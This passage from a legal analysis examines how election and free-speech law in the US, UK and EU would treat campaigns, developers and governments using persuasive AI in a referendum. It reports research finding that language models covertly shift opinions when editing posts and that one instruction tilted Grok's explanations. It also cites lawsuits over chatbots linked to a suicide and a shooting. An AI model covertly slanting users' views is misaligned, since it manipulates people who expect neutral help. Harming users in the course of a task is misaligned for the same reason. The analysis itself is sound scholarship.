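Disclosure statutes may still fail to cover an AI conversation. State law governs most ballot measures, but the federal rules for candidates show the difficulty. They require labels on internet messages placed for a fee on another person's website or app, on political committees' websites, and on a committee's emails if it sends more than 500 that are substantially similar. An advertisement inviting people to talk to the AI would need a label. But the email rule was written with form letters in mind, and a committee that held the conversations by email could argue that no two emails were substantially similar, because the AI wrote each one for a particular reader.

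Unpaid volunteers have a broader exemption. *Testimony of Ari Cohn* (Cohn 2023), given to a Senate committee, praises the rules that let citizens share their political views online without heavy regulation. Since 2006 the FEC has generally not counted an individual's unpaid internet activity as a contribution to a campaign. A volunteer with a good AI system might now write to thousands of people in an evening, far more than she could have when the FEC adopted that rule, and the exemption doesn't limit how many.

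A California law bans using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them into thinking it is human. The AI in the test case complies by identifying itself as a bot. The AI in variant (b) also complies, because it hides its sponsor but does not pretend to be human.

Telephone law depends on the recipient's consent. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice that told them to save their votes for November. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, which generally requires prior consent for calls to mobile phones that use such voices. The ruling applies even if the call discloses that the voice is AI and everything said is true. It doesn't cover the test case, because those conversations are in text,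 and a federal appeals court held in 2023 that a text message has no "voice" under that law. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law.

### Lies about how to vote

States may punish lies about when, where and how to vote. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that it did not doubt states' power to ban messages meant to mislead voters about "voting requirements and procedures". Cohn, who opposes most restrictions on election speech, accepts these laws because the facts are easy to check and banning false statements about them hardly affects political debate.

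Even a deliberate lie about voting can be hard to prosecute. Days before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey, who had about 51,000 Twitter followers, posted pictures telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him under a federal law against conspiring to injure people in exercising their rights. In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the Second Circuit reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he conspired with anyone. They relied on a private chat group where others had discussed similar pictures, but the group received more than 600 messages a day, and no evidence showed that he had read the dozen that were relevant. The court did not decide whether the statute covers lies about voting procedure.

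Both sides accepted that Mackey would have committed no crime under this statute if he had acted alone, since it requires "two or more persons". The Second Circuit suggested that Congress might have limited the law in this way because people who work together are more likely to succeed, and can achieve more complicated things, than one criminal could. AI weakens that reasoning, because one person can now use it to write the lies, translate them and discuss them with half a million voters. The AI doesn't count as a second person, so the statute wouldn't cover this operation, even though it might once have needed hundreds of people.

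Other laws may cover someone acting alone, but prosecutions under them can fail. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls that imitated Biden's voice, faced state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025. The FCC had already fined him $6 million, mainly for the false caller ID.

None of these laws affects an AI that tells the truth, and an AI that lies about the tax proposal itself is also mostly safe. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions.

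### The fate of deepfake laws

Many states have recently tried to ban deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings. Federal courts have blocked several of these laws.

California's law covered fake audio, images and video likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, had made one in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire". In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a U.S. District Court in California accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found the law much too broad and too vague. It also objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

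California argued that the law was like a ban on fraud because it concerned falsehoods meant to manipulate voters into changing their votes. Judge John Mendez replied that fraud requires reliance and actual injury, and that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough. If a state can't treat changing votes by deception as a legal injury, it will find it even harder to do so when the votes are changed by true statements.

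Mendez also struck down a companion law that would have made platforms remove election deepfakes, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed their main briefs in early 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers.

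Hawaii's law came closer to treating persuasion itself as a harm. It banned recklessly distributing deceptive media despite a risk of hurting a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Every campaign tries to change how people vote, so only the word "deceptive" separated the banned media from ordinary campaign material. A federal judge struck the law down in January 2026, finding that it restricted "constitutionally protected political speech" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

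In September 2026 a judge in Montana stopped the state from enforcing its deepfake law against a political committee and its treasurer. The committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order let the committee go ahead with its general election advertising. The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer.

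Minnesota's law has lasted longer. It bans political deepfakes for 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during voting. The social media company X has challenged it, but FindLaw reports that in December 2025 a judge found X had no standing to bring one of its claims. In February 2026, an appeals panel also declined to block the law. Even if the courts uphold it, the law would not cover the test case, because a text conversation contains no fake recording.

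### Bribes, threats and the polling place

It is a crime to pay someone for voting when federal candidates are on the ballot. A campaign that offered people $10 to talk to its AI would probably not break this rule if they could keep the money regardless of whether or how they voted. Such payments might get many more people to start a conversation. If every 100 conversations produced 21 extra supporters, as the experiment on basic income found, the campaign would spend about $48 per extra supporter.

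Laws against intimidation apply to anyone who threatens a voter, whether in person or by machine. An AI would break them if it warned a voter that her boss would find out how she had voted. Telling her accurately that a tax proposal would cost her $400 a year may frighten her just as much, but it is an argument about the measure's consequences rather than a threat.

Polling place rules go further, because they restrict peaceful and truthful persuasion. Tennessee bans campaigners from asking for votes or displaying campaign material within 100 feet of a polling place entrance. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), one of the few cases where a restriction on political speech has survived strict scrutiny. Justice Harry Blackmun's leading opinion relied on a long history of bribery and intimidation around the polls. Every state had adopted some kind of restricted zone,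 and ordinary laws against intimidation had caught only the most blatant cases.

Tennessee's highest court had suggested that 25 feet would be enough. Blackmun noted that it takes about 15 seconds to walk the other 75 feet, and said the state had decided that those seconds "should be their own". The 100-foot zone seems to protect voters' peace of mind as well as their safety. In 2018 the Court similarly accepted that a state may keep the inside of a polling place as "an island of calm", although it struck down Minnesota's vague ban on political clothing there.

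Blackmun's reasoning is unusually useful to states concerned about AI, because it lets them protect voters from speech that is neither false nor threatening. But legislatures wrote these laws for campaigners who are physically present, and a voter queuing outside a polling station can now argue with a campaign's AI on her phone. A state could probably require her to put the phone away, as Texas does near its voting stations.

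A state cannot ban all campaign advocacy on election day. In 1962 James Mills, a newspaper editor in Birmingham, Alabama, published an editorial on the day the city voted on its form of government. Alabama prosecuted him under a law against urging people on election day to vote a particular way. The Supreme Court held in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966) that "no test of reasonableness" could save the law. Alabama had wanted to protect voters from last-minute claims that nobody had time to answer, and a legislature would probably give the same reason for silencing AI on the day of a referendum.

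### Undue influence in British elections

Undue influence at elections is a crime in Britain, and Parliament rewrote the offence in the Elections Act 2022. It covers violence, damage to property or reputation, causing financial loss, and threats of any of these. It also covers spiritual injury, "undue spiritual pressure", other acts designed to intimidate, and deceiving people about how an election is run. The offender must be trying to make someone vote a certain way or not at all, or otherwise interfering with their freedom to vote. The list doesn't include truthful argument about the issues, however effective.

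Spiritual pressure is the most interesting form of undue influence for AI, because it needs neither a lie nor an ordinary threat. In 2014 Lutfur Rahman won re-election as mayor of Tower Hamlets in London. Shortly before the vote, a Bengali newspaper published a letter signed by 101 Muslim religious leaders urging support for him. In *Erlam v Rahman* (2015), Richard Mawrey, who tried the case as election commissioner, held that the letter was undue spiritual influence under the old version of the offence, because it presented voting for Rahman as a religious duty. He annulled the election on this and several other grounds, including bribery and false statements about a rival.

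Mawrey thought a court should consider the audience, and that a community respectful of authority might give way where a more politically experienced one would not. That approach could help voters who treat an AI as an oracle. It could also be called condescending, since it lets a judge decide that some communities are less able than others to think about a letter. The campaign's AI claims no religious authority. An app that acted as a spiritual guide and told believers that God required a Yes vote would be at much greater legal risk.

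Other British rules restrict who may try to persuade voters. Police officers may not "endeavour to persuade" anyone to vote for or against a candidate in their area. For the last 28 days before a referendum, ministers and publicly funded bodies may not publish material on the issues. That would prevent much of variant (d), in which a ministry pays for the AI. However, the referendum rule dates from 2000, when answering a request for information meant posting a leaflet, and it exempts material provided in response to specific requests. A ministry might claim that a chatbot only answers voters' questions.

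British law does little about lies in a referendum. Making false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct is an offence, but there is no general offence of lying about policy. In 2019 the High Court stopped a private prosecution of Boris Johnson over his claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. Variant (b) is more clearly illegal. Since November 2023, most online campaign material from registered campaigners has had to carry the name and address of its promoter.

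### A rule aimed at a powerful medium

Britain also bans political advertising on television and radio. The ban covers referendums and public controversies as well as elections, and applies even to truthful advertisements from named sponsors. Of the rules in this section, it is the closest to a restriction based on how strongly speech affects people.

The charity Animal Defenders International wanted to run a television advertisement that showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The broadcasters' clearance body refused it because the charity's aims were political. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UK's ban on political advertising in broadcasting by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that broadcasting has an "immediate and powerful effect", and that rich groups might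 otherwise buy enough airtime to distort public debate. The charity could still use newspapers, posters, leaflets and the internet.

The ban applies only to broadcasting, so it doesn't prohibit the AI in the test case. But Parliament could use some of the same arguments to defend a law that extended the ban to conversations with campaign AI. It would have better evidence of persuasive power than the judges had for television in 2013, since experiments have found newer AI models more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. A voter could still read the campaign's leaflets and watch its speeches.

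Two of the court's reasons apply less well to AI. The majority thought the internet had less impact than broadcasting partly because people choose what to look at online. A voter similarly chooses to accept a conversation with the AI, whereas a television advertisement interrupts another programme. The court also considered television advertising dangerous because it was both powerful and expensive, which gave the rich an advantage. If AI persuasion is powerful and cheap, a ban might hurt poor campaigns most, and to justify it Parliament would need to show that only some campaigns could get the best systems.

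American courts would reject such a law, because *Buckley* bars the government from restricting the loudest speakers to protect debate. When the ban on political advertising reached the House of Lords in 2008, Lady Hale said that people in Britain and elsewhere in Europe did not want the highest spenders to decide their government's policies. The narrow vote in Strasbourg shows that even European judges disagreed about how far to take this principle.

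### Is a conversation an advertisement?

The European Union takes a milder approach through Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025. It requires labels and records for political advertising and restricts the use of personal data to choose an audience, but it does not ban the advertising itself. The regulation covers the test case only if a conversation with an AI counts as an advertisement.

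The definition broadly covers preparing or delivering a message "by any means" if the message is designed and likely to influence the result of a referendum, and it includes both work a campaign does in-house and services it pays for. The AI's messages in the test case seem to qualify, because a campaign delivers them to win votes. A sceptic could object that a sponsor composes and approves an advertisement, while the AI makes up its answers as it goes along. That objection is unconvincing under such a broad definition, and accepting it would let any campaign escape the rules by replacing its leaflets with a chatbot. The exemption for people who discuss the referendum with friends in a personal capacity does not cover a campaign's AI, which has no such capacity.

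If the regulation applies, the campaign must label the conversation as political advertising, name the sponsor and the referendum, and link to a notice with details such as the amount spent. The opening notice in the test case does part of this. Hiding the sponsor, as in variant (b), would be illegal. In the three months before the vote, companies may not sell political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU.

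The record-keeping rules are harder to apply to an AI than to a poster. Providers of advertising services must keep information about each advertisement for seven years, but the AI might produce half a million different conversations, and it is unclear whether the advertisement is the whole set, each transcript or the instructions behind them all. Transcripts would most help opponents answer the AI's arguments, but publishing them could expose what voters had said about themselves.

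The data rules might affect what the AI says. A campaign may use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to this use. It may not build profiles from sensitive data, including political opinions. If a voter tells the AI that she usually votes Green and cares most about rents, and the AI then chooses arguments to suit her, it is automatically processing her political opinions to decide how to persuade her, which looks much like profiling. But the regulation mainly restricts choosing who sees an advertisement, and a person who volunteers an opinion in conversation presumably expects a reply to it. Banning such tailoring would probably make little difference to the campaign, since it adds so little to AI's persuasive effect.

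The EU's AI Act separately lists AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. The advertising regulation's largest effect on the campaign in the test case may be unintended. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the regulation, so a campaign can no longer buy advertisements on Facebook or YouTube that invite voters to talk to its AI, and finding people willing to talk was already its hardest problem.

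## Who is speaking: user, developer or government

Election law depends heavily on who pays for a message, and First Amendment protection depends partly on who is speaking. The speaker is hard to identify when an AI writes the message. In the test case, a campaign group chooses which side to argue for and a developer built the model, but nobody at either organisation reads most of the sentences before they reach voters.

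### Does anyone speak through an AI?

Few lawyers think today's AI systems have constitutional rights of their own. The closest precedent may be a 1983 case about Blackie the Talking Cat, in which a federal appeals court said Blackie was not a person and so had no protection under the Bill of Rights. Any protection for what an AI writes therefore has to come from the rights of a human being, who could be its developer, user or reader.

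Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that neither the developer nor the user is speaking. He contrasts AI models with *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, whose creator designed it to convey a message about such states. The developer of a general-purpose model wants it to be able to say almost anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably had no message. Developers can train a model to hold broad values, but parents do that with children too. If a child taught to be kind says she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody takes this as a statement by her mother, who may not like Jennifer.

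Salib treats users much the same way. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine, the poem is Betty's speech, and he thinks it makes no difference if Betty is a chatbot. Amber becomes the speaker only if she reads the poem and decides to repeat it. The First Amendment would still give AI output some protection, because people have an interest in reading it and using it to produce their own speech. But courts would review restrictions on it less strictly, often under intermediate scrutiny or something weaker.

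*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, takes the opposite view and bases it on the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee requested it in writing. The Court relied on Corliss Lamont's right to receive the *Peking Review*, not on any right of its publisher in China. Barthold concludes that Americans have the same right to read what an AI writes.

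He also thinks that developers speak through their models, because they choose the training data and set rules for the answers, much as an editor does. In 2024, critics blamed Google when its image generator produced historically absurd pictures, including black Nazis, and Google soon changed the system. Barthold takes this as a sign that people understood the pictures as Google's expression. But people also blame a carmaker for faulty brakes. The episode shows that the public held Google responsible for the pictures, not that people thought Google was saying something through them.

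Sunstein bases protection for AI speech on the rights of human speakers and listeners. Without that protection, he points out, a government could pass a law that "no bot may speak ill of the president". He is less sure that developers can claim the speech of a system that acts independently as their own. He writes that if the government silenced Frankenstein's monster, it probably would not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights.

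Readers' rights may also be weaker than speakers' rights. In 1972 the Supreme Court accepted that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, in person, but still let the government refuse him a visa. The decision relied heavily on the government's power over the country's borders, so an AI conversation seems closer to the magazine in *Lamont* than to Mandel's visit.

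Readers' interests can also support regulation. Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* reports a talk by the researcher Inyoung Cheong, who argues that people have a right to form their ideas without being manipulated. She draws partly on cases about "captive audiences", who cannot escape a speaker, and suggests that the public may already be captive to about seven large AI companies. The voter in the test case is not captive, because she can close the conversation. Someone who relies on one assistant for most of her information is closer to Cheong's description.

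Constitutional free-speech rights restrain governments, not private companies, so Cheong's theory would not let a voter sue a developer for distorting her thinking. It could help a legislature defend a law restricting such distortion. Even then, Cheong thinks companies might well win by claiming editorial discretion.

### What *Garcia* decided

An American court first considered these arguments in detail in a case about a teenage boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

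In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. A report published by the Free Speech Center includes the qualifier "at this stage", which left the question open. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and other protected media, but she wanted to know how it resembled them. According to Courthouse News, she said the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

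Judge Conway left open for later in the case whether chatbot output is speech, though some news coverage treated her decision as a ruling that it is not. She also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", so the First Amendment remained relevant whatever she decided about the company's own rights.

The free-speech group FIRE, one of the ruling's critics, calls the judge's analysis of the issue cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

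In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance. Two other lawsuits may produce some:

- The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim.
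- The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI. On 24 July 2026 Google failed to have the case dismissed, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

The plaintiffs in these lawsuits need courts to treat AI output in different ways. Starbuck has to show that Google published the false statements, so he needs the court to treat the AI's words as Google's communication. Plaintiffs like Garcia have a stronger case if the court treats the chatbot as a defective product and its words as nobody's speech. A developer that claims its model's answers as its own expression will find it harder to disown them when they are false. None of these lawsuits is about truthful political argument.

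### The campaign's message

The conversations in the test case remain protected on most of these views, because a human group chose the message. Sunstein calls AI "the person's instrument" when someone uses it to produce material, and the campaign uses its AI to argue for one side. Judge Conway's doubts came partly from a 2024 opinion about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a company leaves an AI to decide which posts are hateful. In the test case, the group clearly made such a choice when it decided how it wanted people to vote.

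Even Salib accepts that people can speak through software if they choose its message in advance, as with a bot that reposts messages praising Donald Trump. But he would not usually treat AI text as a user's speech until the user has reviewed it. Here the campaign chooses the conclusion, the AI chooses the arguments, and no campaign could review half a million conversations. A state might therefore argue that "vote No" is the campaign's own speech but that the forty claims supporting it are not anyone's speech.

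A court would probably reject that distinction in a case about a referendum. Salib developed his argument to defend safety rules, such as one that stops a model from giving instructions for a chemical weapon. A law against persuasive referendum AI would restrict a political message that a human group wanted to send, whoever worded it. The campaign could also remove most of the distinction by having its staff approve a few thousand claims and letting the AI choose among them. This would take little work, and the AI might persuade voters almost as well.

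### When an assistant leans one way

In variant (e), the slant is the developer's own and no campaign is involved. Something similar can happen by accident, because models often change the opinions in a text they were told only to edit.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the voice and meaning of what people had written. Automated classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Models from all five families shifted the opinions expressed in a consistent direction on most topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

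The shifts only partly matched the opinions that the models gave when asked directly. For instance, the models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to turn posts against it when editing them. A regulator who tested an assistant by asking for its opinions could therefore miss how it changes other people's opinions.

The researchers then modelled what happens when an AI edits what people say to one another. In the simplest version, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly shared. People form their opinions partly from their original view and partly from the posts they read. The AI pulls each post towards a position that it treats as neutral. If λ is the weight people give their original view, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives editing, then:

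long-run shift in average opinion = shift from one round of editing × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose average support for a proposal is 40 out of 100 and the AI treats 60 as neutral. Let m be 0.8, so each edit moves a post a fifth of the way to 60, and the average post goes from 40 to 44. People read these posts, adjust their views and write new ones, which the AI edits in turn. If λ is 0.3, average support eventually settles at about 46.4, a shift of 6.4 points, compared with 4 from one round of editing. In simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with 60% of users letting an AI edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect.

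These results come from simulations, and nobody has observed the effect in a real population. The simulations assume that people who use the AI always publish its version and that readers respond to it as if it were the writer's own view. The effect of one campaign conversation fades, but the simulations suggest that built-in slant could last longer because an editing tool applies its bias again with every post.

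### One line in Grok's instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested whether a company's design choices can create a slant. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which its AI model, Grok, gives background on a post. The researchers used the instructions X publishes for this feature to have Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. This produced 1,170 short claims, which another AI model sorted by the side they favoured.

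Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts favoring abortion rights. For posts favoring abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For anti-abortion posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated tests of the same posts, the estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points.

The researchers then removed X's four main guidelines one at a time. When they removed the one telling Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the gap shrank by about 20 points, and they could no longer distinguish any bias from chance.

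The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so the audit doesn't show that X wanted to influence anyone's view of it. The audit also covered only that subject, using posts from 2016. But it weakens part of Salib's argument. He doubted that developers could make a general-purpose model express a chosen message, yet a single sentence tilted this model's answers on a political question. A developer that wrote its view of a referendum into the model's instructions could presumably tilt the answers further.

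Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that slant of this kind is "still legal" in the European Union. The AI Act's high-risk category for systems meant to influence votes would not apply, because an editing tool or a feature that explains posts has a different purpose. Developers of the most powerful models must assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, but the researchers doubt that a slight slant in someone's post would qualify.

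The EU's Digital Services Act is more promising because it requires very large platforms to examine their effects on elections and public debate. But nobody has yet shown that slanted edits change votes, and the researchers think it is unclear whether a judge would treat such edits as a systemic risk.

In variant (e), unlike these examples, the company means its assistant to favour one side. If an investigator found internal messages showing that the aim was to win the referendum, the high-risk category might apply. The developer would then have duties such as managing risks, testing for bias and keeping records, but that status alone would not make the slant illegal. Without such messages, it could be very hard to tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one.

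### Editorial judgement

An American developer would probably defend its slant as editorial judgement, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. Most Supreme Court justices agreed that a platform engages in protected expression when it chooses and arranges posts for its main feed under its own standards. A state may not interfere with those choices just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

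The Court did not settle whether the laws were valid. It sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. In Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026), Masnick reports that the Florida case is now heading for trial. According to Masnick, the judge turned down both sides' requests to decide the case without one, but again reasoned that the First Amendment protects content moderation.

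*Moody* fits the developer in variant (e) fairly well. A company that deliberately builds an endorsement of one side of a referendum into its assistant can say that it has made an editorial choice, just as a newspaper may. It can answer Barrett's question easily, because human beings chose the view. A developer whose model leans one way only because of patterns in its training data has a weaker claim to be speaking.

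Evidence that a developer meant to sway voters would strengthen its claim to constitutional protection in the United States, but could bring its assistant under stricter rules in the European Union.

The comparison with a newspaper is weakest on openness. Readers usually know that an editorial is the paper's opinion, but someone who asks an assistant how a tax proposal works may take a slanted answer for a neutral one. A state could try to make developers disclose such slants, but the rule would be hard to write, because officials would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer, and the Supreme Court in *Moody* was hostile to government attempts to correct the balance of private speech.

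Regulators could more easily challenge a developer over its own advertising. If a company promoted its assistant as politically neutral while instructing it to favour one side, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the company had deceived customers about its product. The agency would have to decide only whether the company had kept its promise, not which side was right about the referendum. It would have a harder time acting against a company that made no claim of neutrality or disclosed its slant in the terms of service.

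### Could slant be a campaign contribution?

Slanted answers might also count as a contribution to the campaign they help. Under federal rules, a contribution can be anything of value, not just money, given to influence a federal election.

The Federal Election Commission has rejected similar claims about technology companies. In 2023 it dismissed a Republican complaint that Google's email service had helped Democrats by sending more Republican fundraising messages to spam. It accepted that Google filtered email for commercial reasons and not to influence the election. A developer could make the same argument for a guideline that makes its assistant livelier or more popular, even if it happens to favour one party.

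That defence would fail if the company tilted its answers at a campaign's request. Free political help that a company coordinates with a candidate is generally an illegal corporate contribution. If the company acted independently, *Citizens United* would protect its right to spend money on political speech. It might also claim the exemption that keeps news organisations' commentary from counting as campaign spending, though Congress wrote that exemption for broadcasters, newspapers and magazines.

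None of these federal rules covers a state ballot measure, and states may not limit contributions to ballot measure campaigns. So even if a slant counted as a contribution under state law, the campaign would mainly have to report it. Officials would also have to value it, normally at the market price of what the donor provides, but developers do not openly sell slanted answers about referendums.

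### When the government speaks

The speaker is easiest to identify in variant (d). A ministry pays for the AI and decides what it argues for, so the speech is the government's. This makes the conversations harder to challenge under American law, because the First Amendment's free-speech clause restricts what governments do to other people's speech, not what they say themselves.

Under the Supreme Court's government-speech doctrine, a government stating its own position does not have to present every side. Otherwise, officials could not run an anti-smoking campaign without also promoting cigarettes. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a small religious group wanted to put a monument to its teachings in a Utah park that already had a Ten Commandments monument. The Court held that the city was speaking through the permanent monuments it accepted, so it could turn this one down.

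The doctrine can even cover messages that do not mention the government. In 2005 the Court let the federal government make cattle producers pay for the "Beef. It's What's for Dinner" advertisements, although some of them objected and many of the advertisements credited only "America's Beef Producers". Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the government should have to identify itself to rely on the doctrine, because voters cannot hold officials responsible for a message they do not know is official. His argument would be much stronger against a ministry that used an AI to conceal that it was the speaker.

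American governments face limits on propaganda, mainly from statutes and spending rules. Since the 1950s Congress has barred federal agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, applies this mainly to self-promotion, purely partisan material and covert messages. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule by having 980 people post a message on social media that it had written to support its own clean-water policy. The message reached about 1.8 million people, who could not tell that the agency had written it. A federal agency that hid its sponsorship of an AI would face a similar objection. If the AI announced its sponsor, as in the test case, most of the objection would disappear.

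The Hatch Act of 1939 bars most federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election. It mainly covers campaigning for parties and candidates, so it does little to restrict campaigning on a ballot measure that no party has adopted. It also exempts the president and vice president, and enforcement against senior officials can depend on the president. In 2019 the office that enforces the act recommended dismissing a White House adviser for repeated violations, but the president kept her on.

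California has a rule that fits variant (d) much better. Its parks department spent public money promoting a 1974 ballot measure to fund parks, and a taxpayer sued. In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a public agency may give voters a fair presentation of the facts but may not spend public money on campaigning without clear authorisation. In unclear cases, courts should look at the "style, tenor and timing" of the material. An AI that made only true claims, all for one side, in the weeks before the vote would probably fail that test.

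At least one federal appeals court has found no constitutional problem here. In 2006 it let an Ohio city spend public money arguing its side in local ballot campaigns, because the city was entitled to speak about its own affairs. Where there is no rule like California's, a government could probably run the AI in variant (d) openly.

### Persuasion and threats by officials

A government that wants help from private companies must respect a different limit, which the Supreme Court explained in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance and banking regulator, publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights. The association alleged that she also told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business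 with gun groups.

The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, showed a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise the association and try hard to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not use the state's power to "punish or suppress disfavored expression", even by pressuring a third party. Courts consider how the official spoke, whether she had power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

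Under *Vullo*, a minister could ask an AI developer to make its assistant more favourable to the government's side of a referendum, but could not hint that a developer who refused would face an investigation. In practice, requests and threats may be hard to separate, because a large developer depends on governments for contracts, permits and favourable rules, and may fear retaliation even if no one threatens it.

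Users would also struggle to prove that the government had pressured a developer. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had disappeared blamed pressure from federal officials. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because they had not shown a close enough link between the officials' requests and the platforms' decisions about their posts. A voter who noticed that her AI assistant had begun to favour the government would probably have even less evidence.

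A government can also influence AI as a customer. In July 2025 the White House ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and do not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity programmes. Barthold thinks the order might be constitutional, because a government may choose the AI it uses for its own work, but that applying it to all models would clearly be unlawful. In practice the order could still affect the models other customers get, since a developer might find it cheaper to sell everyone the version that satisfied the government.

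### An incumbent with the best persuader

The hardest case for American free-speech law may be a government that has the most persuasive AI and uses it openly. Such a government has little need to censor its opponents, because it can win more of the arguments voters have even when opponents publish what they like. *Vullo* would not help those opponents. It bars officials from using threats to suppress speech, which this government would have less need to do, and it lets them persuade as forcefully as they wish.

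The usual justification for letting governments speak so freely is that voters who dislike what a government says can elect officials who will say something else. In a 2000 case about student fees, the Supreme Court said that a government is "accountable to the electorate and the political process for its advocacy". That safeguard works poorly if the advocacy determines how people vote. The more persuasive the government's AI is, the less an election victory shows that voters independently approved of how the government used it.

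A government would also find it easier to get people to talk to its AI, which is the main difficulty for a private campaign. People already have to deal with the government about taxes, benefits and licences, so it could offer the AI at the end of an online form.

The danger is still speculative. Nobody has tested whether a government's AI persuades people as well as one used by a campaign or a research project, and many people distrust officials enough to discount what they hear. Voters also judge an incumbent on things they experience themselves, such as prices and hospital queues. The effect of a conversation also fades, although a government can sometimes choose the date of the vote and could hold it before that happens.

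Legislatures have far more freedom to restrict government speech than the private campaign in the test case. A public agency has no First Amendment right to campaign against the wishes of the legislature that created it. A state could bar its agencies from using AI to argue about a pending vote, or make them publish the AI's instructions, without satisfying strict scrutiny. Congress could attach similar conditions to federal agencies' funding, though it would find it harder to control what a president says personally.

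Such a law would deny the governing party the use of public funds, official data and the government's daily contact with voters. The party could still run the same AI with private money, because politicians keep their own rights when they campaign. The main obstacle is that the legislators who would have to pass the law often belong to the party it would restrict. They have more reason to support it when they expect to lose the next election.

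## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a short list of AI practices, starting with manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). Unlike consumer law, which protects people only as customers, and fraud law, which mainly protects their money, this ban covers any kind of decision, including how to vote. It requires neither a lie nor a threat. Of the rules now in force, it looks the most likely to stop the campaign in the test case.

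The ban has applied since February 2025, both to companies that supply an AI system and to organisations that use one. An authority has to establish four elements:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
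3. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

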